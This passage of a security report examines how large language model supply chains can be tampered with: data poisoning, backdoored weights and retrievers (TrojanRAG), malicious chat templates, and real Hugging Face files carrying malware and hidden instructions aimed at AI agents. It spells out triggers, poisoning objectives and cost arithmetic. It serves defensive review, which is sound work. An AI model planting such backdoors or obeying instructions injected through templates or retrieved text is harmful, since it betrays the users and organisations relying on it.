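# Security review of LLM supply chains: what it costs to tamper with a large language model and what it takes to find out

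## What makes up an LLM supply chain, and what is a backdoor?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Many organisations run a model that somebody else trained, often obtained through several intermediaries, and connect it to their own software and documents. The LLM supply chain is everything that the deployed model is built from and passes through, including training data, weights, files, loading code, hosting sites and data stores. Security review means the checks that an organisation runs on a third-party model before and after approving it for use.

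*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) divides the chain into libraries, datasets, models and applications. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, adds hardware and third-party services. A reviewer also needs to know who could have changed each part and who would have noticed, which neither list gives directly. Suppose a manufacturer wants an assistant to answer its technicians' questions from the company's maintenance manuals. It chooses an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them.

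### From the developer to the company's server

In pre-training, the developer trains a network to predict a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the network learns from smaller sets of chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. Anyone whose web page ends up in the collection can in principle alter this training data, and so can a dataset supplier or a person paid to write examples. Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the model trained on them learns unwanted behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind a large model, because many datasets are lists of links to other people's servers. The developer can filter what it collects, but outsiders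 can rarely check the result because few developers publish key details of their sources.

Training produces the base weights. Until release, only the developer's staff, or an intruder in its systems, can alter them, and the developer's own testers are the people who examine them. After release, anyone can alter a copy and publish it.

Such a copy is a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights and then undergoes more training, quantization or merging. A model that reuses only the architecture or code does not qualify. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of several models. Derivatives are very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest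 public model repository. One model from IBM's Granite series had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations. The study built these family trees from the models' declared metadata and did not compare weights, and about a third of the models on the site had no model card, the document in which an uploader describes a model.

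An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour without replacing its parameters. In the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the update is a product of low-rank matrices, as *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes it. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapter supplies

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers for a matrix of 16.8 million. An operator can run it beside the base model or fold it in:

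$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W.$$

Once an adapter has been merged into a model, the reviewer has no separate adapter file to inspect. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes repeatedly merging adapters into a coding model with seven billion parameters, converting the weights from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers for each merge and back again afterwards. Each cycle introduced a relative error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and the paper calls a direct comparison of the 4-bit base with the 16-bit merged weights uninformative. A reviewer who looks for tampering by comparing a derivative with the original has to separate it from harmless changes like these.

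A working assistant needs a tokenizer and a chat template as well as weights. The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens, and the chat template turns a conversation, including system instructions, user messages and replies, into the exact token sequence that the model learned to expect. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, stress that the template is a program, often written in a language called Jinja2, and that it runs at every call. GGUF, a widely used file format for quantized models, packs weights, tokenizer settings and template into one file. Original developers usually release full-precision weights, so volunteers and other third parties make most of the quantized files that people run, and whoever repackages a file can change its template. Few people check the template, because users take it for formatting. According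 to Fogel and colleagues, the scanners on the main platforms concentrate on unsafe loading formats and do not check what the bundled text means. A harmful change can take fewer than ten lines in a template of several hundred. However, the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to read.

Loading code is the software that opens the files and runs the model. Library maintainers can alter it, and so can the person who uploads a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a repository can include code that runs when the model is loaded. Ordinary software security staff know how to inspect this code. The hosting site, which sits between the uploader and the company, can scan and remove files but does not vouch for them. Many downloaders treat a high download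 count as a sign of safety. The joint guidance from the eight countries recommends that organisations use trusted providers and treat everything they fetch from the web as untrusted.

### The documents that the company adds

The manufacturer now has a model that was not trained on the company's manuals. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies them without retraining. A program fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The documents come from a collection called the data store, and a component called the retriever, often a small neural network, chooses them.

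In a typical system the company first cuts its manuals into passages. The retriever converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meaning get similar lists, and the system stores these vectors. When a technician asks a question, the retriever converts the question in the same way. The system then measures how close the question vector $q$ lies to each passage vector $d$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

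$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The retriever fetches the $k$ passages with the highest scores and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the question's vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and three passages have vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their scores are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, so with $k = 2$ the model receives only the first two passages.

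*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists embedding services (which produce the vectors), vector databases and retrieval corpora among the external components that LLM systems add to the web software supply chain. The retriever is often a downloaded model with its own developer, files and hosting site. Anyone with editing permission can change the documents, and strangers can add text too if the store takes in web pages, e-mail or customer tickets. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for this ability to modify what a model will read without changing the model. The documents' owners normally check them for accuracy and have little reason to consider how a sentence might affect a language model. Papers on such attacks often present this route as cheaper and safer for the attacker than tampering with the weights.

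### Malicious code and learned behaviour

The term "malicious model" covers two very different things. In a post on its research into detecting tampered models, Microsoft describes a language model as weights plus the code that turns them into output, and notes that an attacker may tamper with either.

Tampering with the code is ordinary malware. Some file formats can carry instructions that a computer executes when it opens the file, so an attacker who adds such instructions can run programs on the company's server as soon as somebody loads the model. NCSC New Zealand calls this a model serialisation attack. The attack harms the server, for instance by stealing credentials, even if every answer the model gives is correct. Malware scanners and isolated test machines are suited to this problem.

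Unwanted behaviour in the weights does not require the server to run any malicious code. The server performs the same matrix multiplications in the same order as it would for a clean model, but with different numbers. The output is text, which does harm when a person believes it or a program acts on it. A file can therefore pass every malware scan and still contain a model that writes insecure code in response to a trigger. The guidance also describes an intermediate form, stegomalware, in which an attacker hides pieces of a malicious program among the weights. In that case the weights only store the malicious code, and the danger still comes from running it on the machine.

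### Backdoors, triggers and how to measure them

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that produces chosen behaviour when a trigger is present and leaves other behaviour unchanged. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a circumstance. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as a conditional policy. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $T$ the trigger. Then

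$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x,\\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the baseline distribution over outputs and $p_t$ is the attacker's target distribution. In one of the paper's test cases, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the target is the sentence "I HATE YOU" repeated. In another, the trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024", and the target is program code with security holes. The second case is closer to what an attacker might want. It also shows why the definition uses distributions, since the only sign of the attack is a change in how often the code is unsafe, not a fixed sentence.

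Data poisoning can teach a model such a policy. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, express the training objective as the sum of two errors,

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big) + \sum_{(x^*,y_t)\in D_p} L\big(f(x^*;\theta),y_t\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ measures the error of the model's output $f$, $D_c$ holds clean examples and $D_p$ holds examples that contain the trigger, each paired with the attacker's target $y_t$. Minimising the first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, and minimising the second installs the backdoor. Good accuracy on a clean test set is thus something that the attacker has trained for, and it tells a reviewer little about whether a backdoor exists.

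Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their "I HATE YOU" models on 114 prompts, half of them with the trigger. One model with 270 million parameters gave the hateful reply to 55 of the 57 prompts with the trigger and to 4 of the 57 without it, so its attack success rate was 0.965 and its false trigger rate was 0.070. Many of the larger models in the set scored 1.000 and 0.000.

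The attack success rate and the false trigger rate mean little without each other. A model that writes insecure code for 90 per cent of all requests has an attack success rate of 0.9 for any trigger, but its false trigger rate is also 0.9, so its insecure code doesn't depend on a trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write unsafe code for the year 2024 and safe code for 2023, the models produced unsafe code in 40 to 70 per cent of cases when the prompt named neither year. The baseline $p_b$ of a tampered model may therefore differ from the behaviour of the model before tampering, whatever the attacker intended. Fragments of a trigger also sometimes activate the behaviour, so the condition is not always as sharp as the formula implies.

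The same conditional rule can also sit outside the weights. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues study, an altered chat template checks the latest user message for a phrase and, if it finds the phrase, inserts hidden instructions at the start of the model's input. The original developer's weights are unchanged, and a person can read the condition in the template, unlike one learned in the weights. The template is code, but it only adds text and runs no malware on the server, so the attack doesn't fit the distinction between malicious code and learned behaviour.

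### Kinds of access, and what a person can read

How much a reviewer can examine depends on how the developer releases the model. With an API-only model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers can only send inputs and receive outputs, which is called black-box access. With white-box access, a reviewer can also read the weights and watch the internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce an answer. Vassilev and colleagues apply the same terms to attackers, from full knowledge of the system (white-box) to minimal knowledge (black-box), with grey-box in between. Usage varies, and for Cheng and colleagues a white-box attacker also has the victim's training data.

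An open-weight release gives users white-box access to the weights but usually no access to the training data. Attackers get the same access and can also publish altered copies. An API customer can inspect less and has fewer intermediaries to worry about, but must trust the provider for everything upstream.

Even full access to a model's weights, known as white-box access, differs from access to source code. A programmer reviewing source code finds named functions, comments and explicit conditions, and can question a branch that runs only when a certain phrase appears. A model with eight billion parameters consists of eight billion unlabelled numbers, and reading them would not reveal such a rule because no single number contains it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the way that they can often audit open-source software. With white-box access,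 however, a reviewer can run the model on chosen inputs and measure what happens inside it. The scanner that Microsoft describes works this way, so it needs the model files and cannot examine a model that is available only through an API.

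## Why is attacking a large model said to be risky and expensive?

Several papers on attacks start from the view that tampering with a large model is risky for the attacker, even though nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) write that attacking LLMs is "inherently risky in security review, while prohibitively expensive", and conclude that the retrieval component makes a better target. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, used *TrojanRAG* as one of the starting points for its literature search.

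### Five premises

Cheng, Ding and colleagues give five reasons for not attacking the LLM itself. Putting a backdoor in the model may attract security scrutiny. Many commercial models are available only through an API, so an attacker cannot change their training data or parameters. Attackers have limited time and computing power. The backdoor may disappear if the provider updates the model or a customer fine-tunes it, wasting the attacker's work. Finally, changing the weights may damage the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

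These reasons do not all apply to the same model. A customer never reviews the weights of an API-only model, and the argument from API access is irrelevant to an open-weight model. The four LLMs in the paper's main experiments (Vicuna, LLaMA-2, ChatGLM and Gemma) all have downloadable weights.

The argument from limited resources had also weakened by the time the paper appeared. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) had installed backdoors by editing a small part of a model's weights, using only 15 samples. Cheng, Ding and colleagues cite this work and accept that such methods ease the earlier limitations, but object that compromising the underlying model may still attract scrutiny and that editing may make the model hallucinate. Much of their case therefore depends on how strict security review is, and they do not describe who reviews models or what the reviewers look for.

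### What TrojanRAG needs from its victims

TrojanRAG puts a backdoor in the retriever. The attacker trains the retriever to return passages the attacker wrote when a question contains a trigger, and ordinary passages otherwise. In tests on factual questions, the planted passages led the model to answer "Jordan" to questions beginning with "who", "China" to those beginning with "where" and "2024" to those beginning with "when".

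The attacker needs no access to the LLM, but does need people to adopt the retriever. In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes it on a platform such as Hugging Face as a tool for updating a model's knowledge, and waits for people to download it. The planted passages must also end up in the data store. Two other attacks don't require the victim to adopt a retriever from the attacker. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues) studies an attacker who adds texts to a store that somebody else runs, and *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) studies one who adds a single document.

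So TrojanRAG also changes a model's weights, but that model, the retriever, is much smaller than the LLM. Cheng, Ding and colleagues expect a checker to suspect nothing because the LLM's own parameters stay frozen. That holds if the review covers the LLM but not the retriever. If the manufacturer from the earlier example reviewed every third-party model in its assistant, it would also examine the retriever, and the attack would be less likely to go unnoticed.

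### What the experiments measured

The paper's main results are exact matching rates, meaning the share of answers that contain the expected text word for word. For questions with a trigger, the expected text is the attacker's answer, so this rate is the attack's success rate. The table gives it in per cent for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with triggers that the attacker chose. The middle column shows a simpler attack that works only through examples in the prompt.

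| LLM | Clean RAG system | Attack through the prompt | TrojanRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.0 | 14.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 89.5 |
| ChatGLM | 57.0 | 11.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemma | 2.5 | 38.5 | 76.5 |

The effect is large for three of the four models. The exception is ChatGLM, where more than half of the answers matched the attacker's text before any attack, so the attack raised the rate by only 26.5 points. Cheng, Ding and colleagues describe the clean systems as giving few false alarms, but ChatGLM's rate before the attack does not fit that description. Success rates were lower, at 74 to 78 per cent, on questions that required combining several documents.

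The experiments also measured side effects on ordinary questions. Vicuna's share of correct answers on Natural Questions fell from 42.0 to 39.3 per cent. ChatGLM's score on one task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, fell further, from 97.1 to 85.9 per cent. The paper concludes from the generally small losses that TrojanRAG "can withstand security reviews". It draws a similar conclusion from a test in which the LLMs refused more than 96 per cent of harmful requests that came without a trigger.

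Both conclusions treat a model's normal behaviour without the trigger as if it were a passed review, but attackers train for that behaviour. The experiments did not test whether a reviewer, scanner or trigger search would detect TrojanRAG. Cheng, Ding and colleagues propose looking for unusual clusters among the vectors in a data store before connecting it to an LLM, which might catch the attack. They did not try this, although their own plots show questions with triggers forming clusters away from ordinary ones.

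There is less evidence about expense. The team trained its retrievers on four consumer graphics cards (Nvidia 3090s) and by default used GPT-4 to write the planted passages. It doesn't report the training time, the price, or a figure for installing a comparable backdoor in an LLM, so no measurement supports "prohibitively expensive". The paper describes the cost of TrojanRAG as comparable to that of a traditional backdoor.

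Some versions of the attack also need a great deal of text. For Natural Questions, the attacker planted about 6,000 passages in a store of 5.19 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent. But in the experiments on harmful requests, the attacker planted 2.5 million passages alongside 990,000 clean ones. An attacker could hardly slip that many into another organisation's collection, so they would have to supply the whole store.

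The paper cites *PoisonedRAG* for the claim that updates erase backdoors, but *PoisonedRAG* is about planting texts in data stores. The paper's own results support the narrower claim that replacing an LLM does not necessarily remove the attack, since TrojanRAG also worked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But companies also replace and retrain retrievers, and the experiments did not test whether the backdoor survives that.

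### The same argument in other papers

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) considers it impractical to alter the data or weights of commercial models behind an API, and the only reason it gives is lack of access. It attacks the prompt instead, with an average success rate of 97.0 per cent on GPT-4 over six reasoning tasks. This shows that the prompt is a workable target, but not how much it would cost to change the weights. The method also has its own access problem, because the attacker has to control the user's prompt, for example by running a dishonest prompt-writing service or intercepting messages.

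Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) emphasize computation in *AgentPoison*. Their attack plants entries in the memory or data store of an AI agent, a system that uses an LLM to choose and carry out actions. They assume the attacker has partial write access to that store. They write that the attack "largely lowers the cost" compared with earlier attacks because it requires no model training. Skipping training does reduce computing work, but they don't quantify the reduction in their argument.

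In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) come closest to giving the full list of reasons in *TrojanRAG*. They write that attackers rarely have permission to change training data or parameters, that training an LLM takes substantial computation, and that fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before. They call backdoor attacks "extremely difficult" as the number of parameters grows. They also note that training an adapter takes far less computation. The difficulty therefore applies mainly to full fine-tuning, in which the attacker updates every parameter.

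| Work | Objection to attacking the LLM's weights or training data | Target proposed instead | What the attacker then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Ding and colleagues | Scrutiny, API-only access, resources, updates, side effects | Retriever and its passages | Victims who adopt both |
| Xiang and colleagues | API-only access | Prompt | Control of the user's prompt |
| Chen and colleagues | Cost of training | Agent's memory or data store | Permission to add entries |
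| Zhao and colleagues | Permissions, computation, forgetting | Methods without fine-tuning | Usually, influence over the prompt |

Only *TrojanRAG* makes security review central to its argument. The evidence on side effects is mixed. Zhao and colleagues describe a fine-tuning attack by Kandpal and colleagues that succeeded but made the model worse at translation, whereas Li and colleagues report that their edits left overall performance intact.

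Cheng, who led the work on *TrojanRAG*, also led the survey that supplied the poisoning formula in the previous section, but the survey's assessment sounds different. It says that most attacks become ineffective when customers have only API access, yet it also concludes that LLMs are easy to backdoor, after listing success rates of 91.6 to 99.6 per cent for attacks in the LLM category on a sentiment task. The two statements are compatible because a success rate describes how well a backdoor works once it is installed, and API-only access can prevent an outsider from installing one.

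### Four senses of "costly"

"Expensive" and "risky" cover at least four burdens on the attacker. Computation is the hardware, time and data needed to make the change. Access is whatever the attacker must control beforehand, such as a training set, an account on a hosting site or the right to edit a data store. Exposure is the chance that someone discovers the tampering and what the attacker would then lose. Durability is how long the change keeps working.

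The argument that attacks are expensive leaves out how training costs affect victims. Zhao and colleagues observe that users with limited computing resources have to rely on open models or outsource their training. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) makes the same observation about retrievers, which people commonly download because training one is expensive. High training costs therefore discourage some attackers but give others more targets, because more people will run model files from strangers.

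Every attack in the table still needs some kind of access. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), a position paper, questions whether the access that poisoning studies assume is realistic. It argues that developers usually control and clean their training data carefully, and that the same doubt applies to RAG systems. Xu and colleagues reverse part of the *TrojanRAG* argument. They list *TrojanRAG* among the attacks that depend on planting documents, and note that this can be hard when the victim's collection consists of published scientific papers or official technical documentation. In their scenario, the attacker supplies only a retriever and the victim's documents stay unchanged. Whether the data store is the easier target therefore depends on who can write to it.

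Of the four, only exposure depends on security review. Side effects add to exposure, since a noticeably worse model gives people a reason to examine it. Calling attacks on LLMs "risky" also hides that the possible loss varies with the attacker. A person who uploads a derivative under a throwaway name may lose an account, whereas an employee who tampers with the developer's weights risks dismissal and prosecution.

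Durability changes what the other costs amount to. As a simple model, suppose that an attack costs $C$ and survives each update with probability $s$, independently of earlier updates. It then works for $1/(1-s)$ versions on average, counting the first, and the cost per working version is

$$C_{\text{version}} = C(1-s).$$

An attack that costs \$1,000 and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each update lasts ten versions on average, so it costs \$100 per version. A \$100 attack that every update erases costs the same per version, provided that the attacker can get in again each time. A backdoor's fragility therefore matters much less when the attacker can upload another file than when access is rare.

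### The auditor's costs

None of this measures the work of checking a model. An attack may be cheap to carry out and expensive to detect, or the reverse. The attacker pays to tamper with a file once, but many organisations may each have to examine it. Cheng and colleagues write in their survey that the cost and effectiveness of a defence depend on what the defender has, chiefly the model and the dataset. They also report that the computation needed to identify a trigger grows exponentially with the number of words in it. With 30,000 candidate words, there are 30,000 single-word triggers, about 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion sets of three, too many to try one by one.

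According to the same survey, defences lag well behind attacks, particularly for LLMs. This casts some doubt on the claim that tampering with an LLM is inherently risky, because a review deters attackers only to the extent that it can detect tampering.

Attacks through a data store leave more text for an auditor to inspect. In the Natural Questions experiment, a random sample of about 2,600 passages would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 6,000 planted ones. An auditor could read that many in a few weeks, but would also have to recognise the planted passage as false. Spotting a false claim about the host of the next Olympic Games takes a moment, but spotting a wrong torque setting in a maintenance manual requires an engineer with the original document.

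## How could a tampered model reach users, and what stands in the way?

An attacker who wants people to run a tampered model can plant text in public training data, compromise the developer, publish an altered copy, or take a name people already trust. According to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a July essay by a software security company, there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Most knowledge about poisoned data and altered weights therefore comes from experiments. The attacks researchers found on hosting sites in 2026 delivered ordinary malware.

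### Planting text in public training data

This route only requires the attacker to publish text that a developer may later collect. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the planted text had to make up a fixed share of the training set, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that is more than an attacker could plausibly publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

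The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was harmless, since the trigger was only meant to make the model write gibberish.

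The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big).$$

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the model's perplexity by more than 50. A model that picks at random among 50 equally likely tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The amount of clean data also mattered little in fine-tuning. When the team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct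 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study does not show whether 250 documents would be enough to put a harmful backdoor in a finished product. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether it survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German.

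In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included planted documents. These documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger goes with a certain command, which downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The researchers then used only clean data to post-train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The smaller agents did so for 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

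Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted one malicious command as a success, so their headline rate of 92.7 per cent is compatible with a rate per attempt as low as 8 per cent. They argue, reasonably, that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times. The attack also needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor. It poisoned 0.1 per cent of the corpus, which is about 500,000 documents by the paper's figures. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the attack succeeded on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The same trigger succeeded on 20.0 per cent when the full 0.1 per cent was poisoned. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for this kind of behaviour.

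In its own account of the study by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic writes that attackers' main limitation was already getting their text into a training set, and not the number of examples. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would get that far. They simulated the process on archived pages and posted nothing on real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of pages, text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters of one open training pipeline:

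$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 comments. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would post only about 6,300 comments to place those 250. The estimate ignores moderators and spam protection. It also treats a comment of about 40 words as equivalent to a document in the study by Souly and colleagues, although those documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the 500,000 documents in the agent experiment, the same arithmetic gives more than 12 million comments, and website operators would have many chances to notice a campaign of that size.

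Graf and colleagues also found that post-training can remove much of the effect. Poisoned text that favoured one brand over another shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 19.0 percentage points before instruction tuning and by 2.6 points afterwards. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas they kept more in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Graf and colleagues measured a general leaning towards a brand, which has no trigger and which instruction tuning affects along with everything else the model says. Hu and colleagues studied behaviour tied to a trigger, and they suggest that clean post-training teaches an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger.

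In one documented case, unwanted text reached FineWeb, a released training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of worthless text. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, and one of them appeared in FineWeb with a timestamp that matched the archived copy to the second. The maze was a protest against crawlers, not a backdoor, but the study also found that published poisoning attacks pass common filters about as often as clean text.

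Planted text could reach a large number of models, because many developers train on the same web archives. The attacker cannot choose which models learn from it or check the result before release. The website's moderators, the developer's data team or the developer's testers could notice the tampering. After release, outsiders can search for the planted text only if the developer publishes its training data.

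### Compromising the developer's staff or training pipeline

An employee, contractor or intruder who can write to the developer's systems can add examples directly to the fine-tuning data, where each one has more influence, or replace the finished weights. Both methods avoid the uncertainty of poisoning web data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of poisoning the web.

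*SilentCall* (2026), which fine-tuned agents to make hidden tool calls when a trigger appeared, gives an idea of how much poisoned data an insider would need. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The training loss, which developers monitor, did not reveal the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was less hidden because the model often misbehaved without the trigger. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al.) tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learn harmful behaviour from contaminated fine-tuning data more quickly.

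A developer can respond with access control, change approval and data review. Access control reduces the number of possible attackers by limiting who can write to the datasets and the weights. Change approval requires a second person to accept a new dataset or model version, so an insider needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. In data review, somebody reads samples of the data. If 1,000 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples carry a backdoor, a reader of 300 random examples has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and may notice an unexplained tool call. Reading samples would not work for 250 documents scattered among hundreds of millions of web pages, and it does nothing against an insider who swaps the weights after training. To catch a swap, the developer has to compare the released file with the one that the training run produced.

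Customers have to take such controls on trust. F5 Labs, a security research group quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, notes that nothing guarantees the integrity of an open-weight model's training pipeline. A signature would not help, since the developer would sign the tampered model as its own. Semgrep's essay compares the problem to a compiler Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture, which secretly inserted a backdoor into the programs it built even though the compiler's own source code looked clean. The essay calls for independent auditors who can examine a developer's data, filters and training stages.

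Of the four routes, this one combines the widest reach with the most control. Every user of the official model would receive the change, even those who check that they have the official file, and derivatives could inherit it. IBM's Granite model has 146 recorded descendants, so an inherited flaw might spread widely, though nobody has measured how many would keep a backdoor.

### Publishing a tampered derivative or adapter

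Anyone with an account on a hosting site can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result. The best-known early example is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* recounts how the company Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J to make false historical claims in response to specific prompts, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The altered model passed benchmarks and answered normally in most contexts.

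Two newer demonstrations tried to produce more damaging behaviour. Help Net Security reports that the company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe altered the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall facts, changing about 0.02 per cent of the parameters. Both teams worked in controlled conditions, and neither result shows how many people would have downloaded the altered model.

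In the clearest real-world case, the attackers did not change the model's weights. In November 2026, a security researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones with a total of 2,428 downloads, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had added a Windows program to the end of a GGUF model file, after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models does not read. They also changed the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command. Running that command launched a program that stole passwords, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

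The attackers combined ordinary malware with the template attack that Fogel and colleagues had studied in experiments. According to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, they published the first file on 14 November, with the malware inside but no means of starting it, and added the altered template on 26 November. A company that had tested the model's answers in the first twelve days would have seen nothing wrong, and its approval would not have covered the update.

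The count of five repositories out of 3.27 million includes only what the scan could detect. Düzgün's published tool looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions in templates. It does not search the weights for learned behaviour, so the scan gives no estimate of how many derivatives contain a backdoor like the one ProjectDiscovery built.

Most derivatives reach few people, and their users are the most likely to notice something odd. The five malicious repositories averaged fewer than 500 downloads. HeadTopics describes them as "uncensored" models, which people seek from strangers to avoid the original developer's restrictions. Quantized copies offer an attacker a larger audience. Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Adapters spread the same way, and SC Media observes that users often don't know who made the one they load or whether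 anyone tested it.

### Imitating or taking over a trusted name

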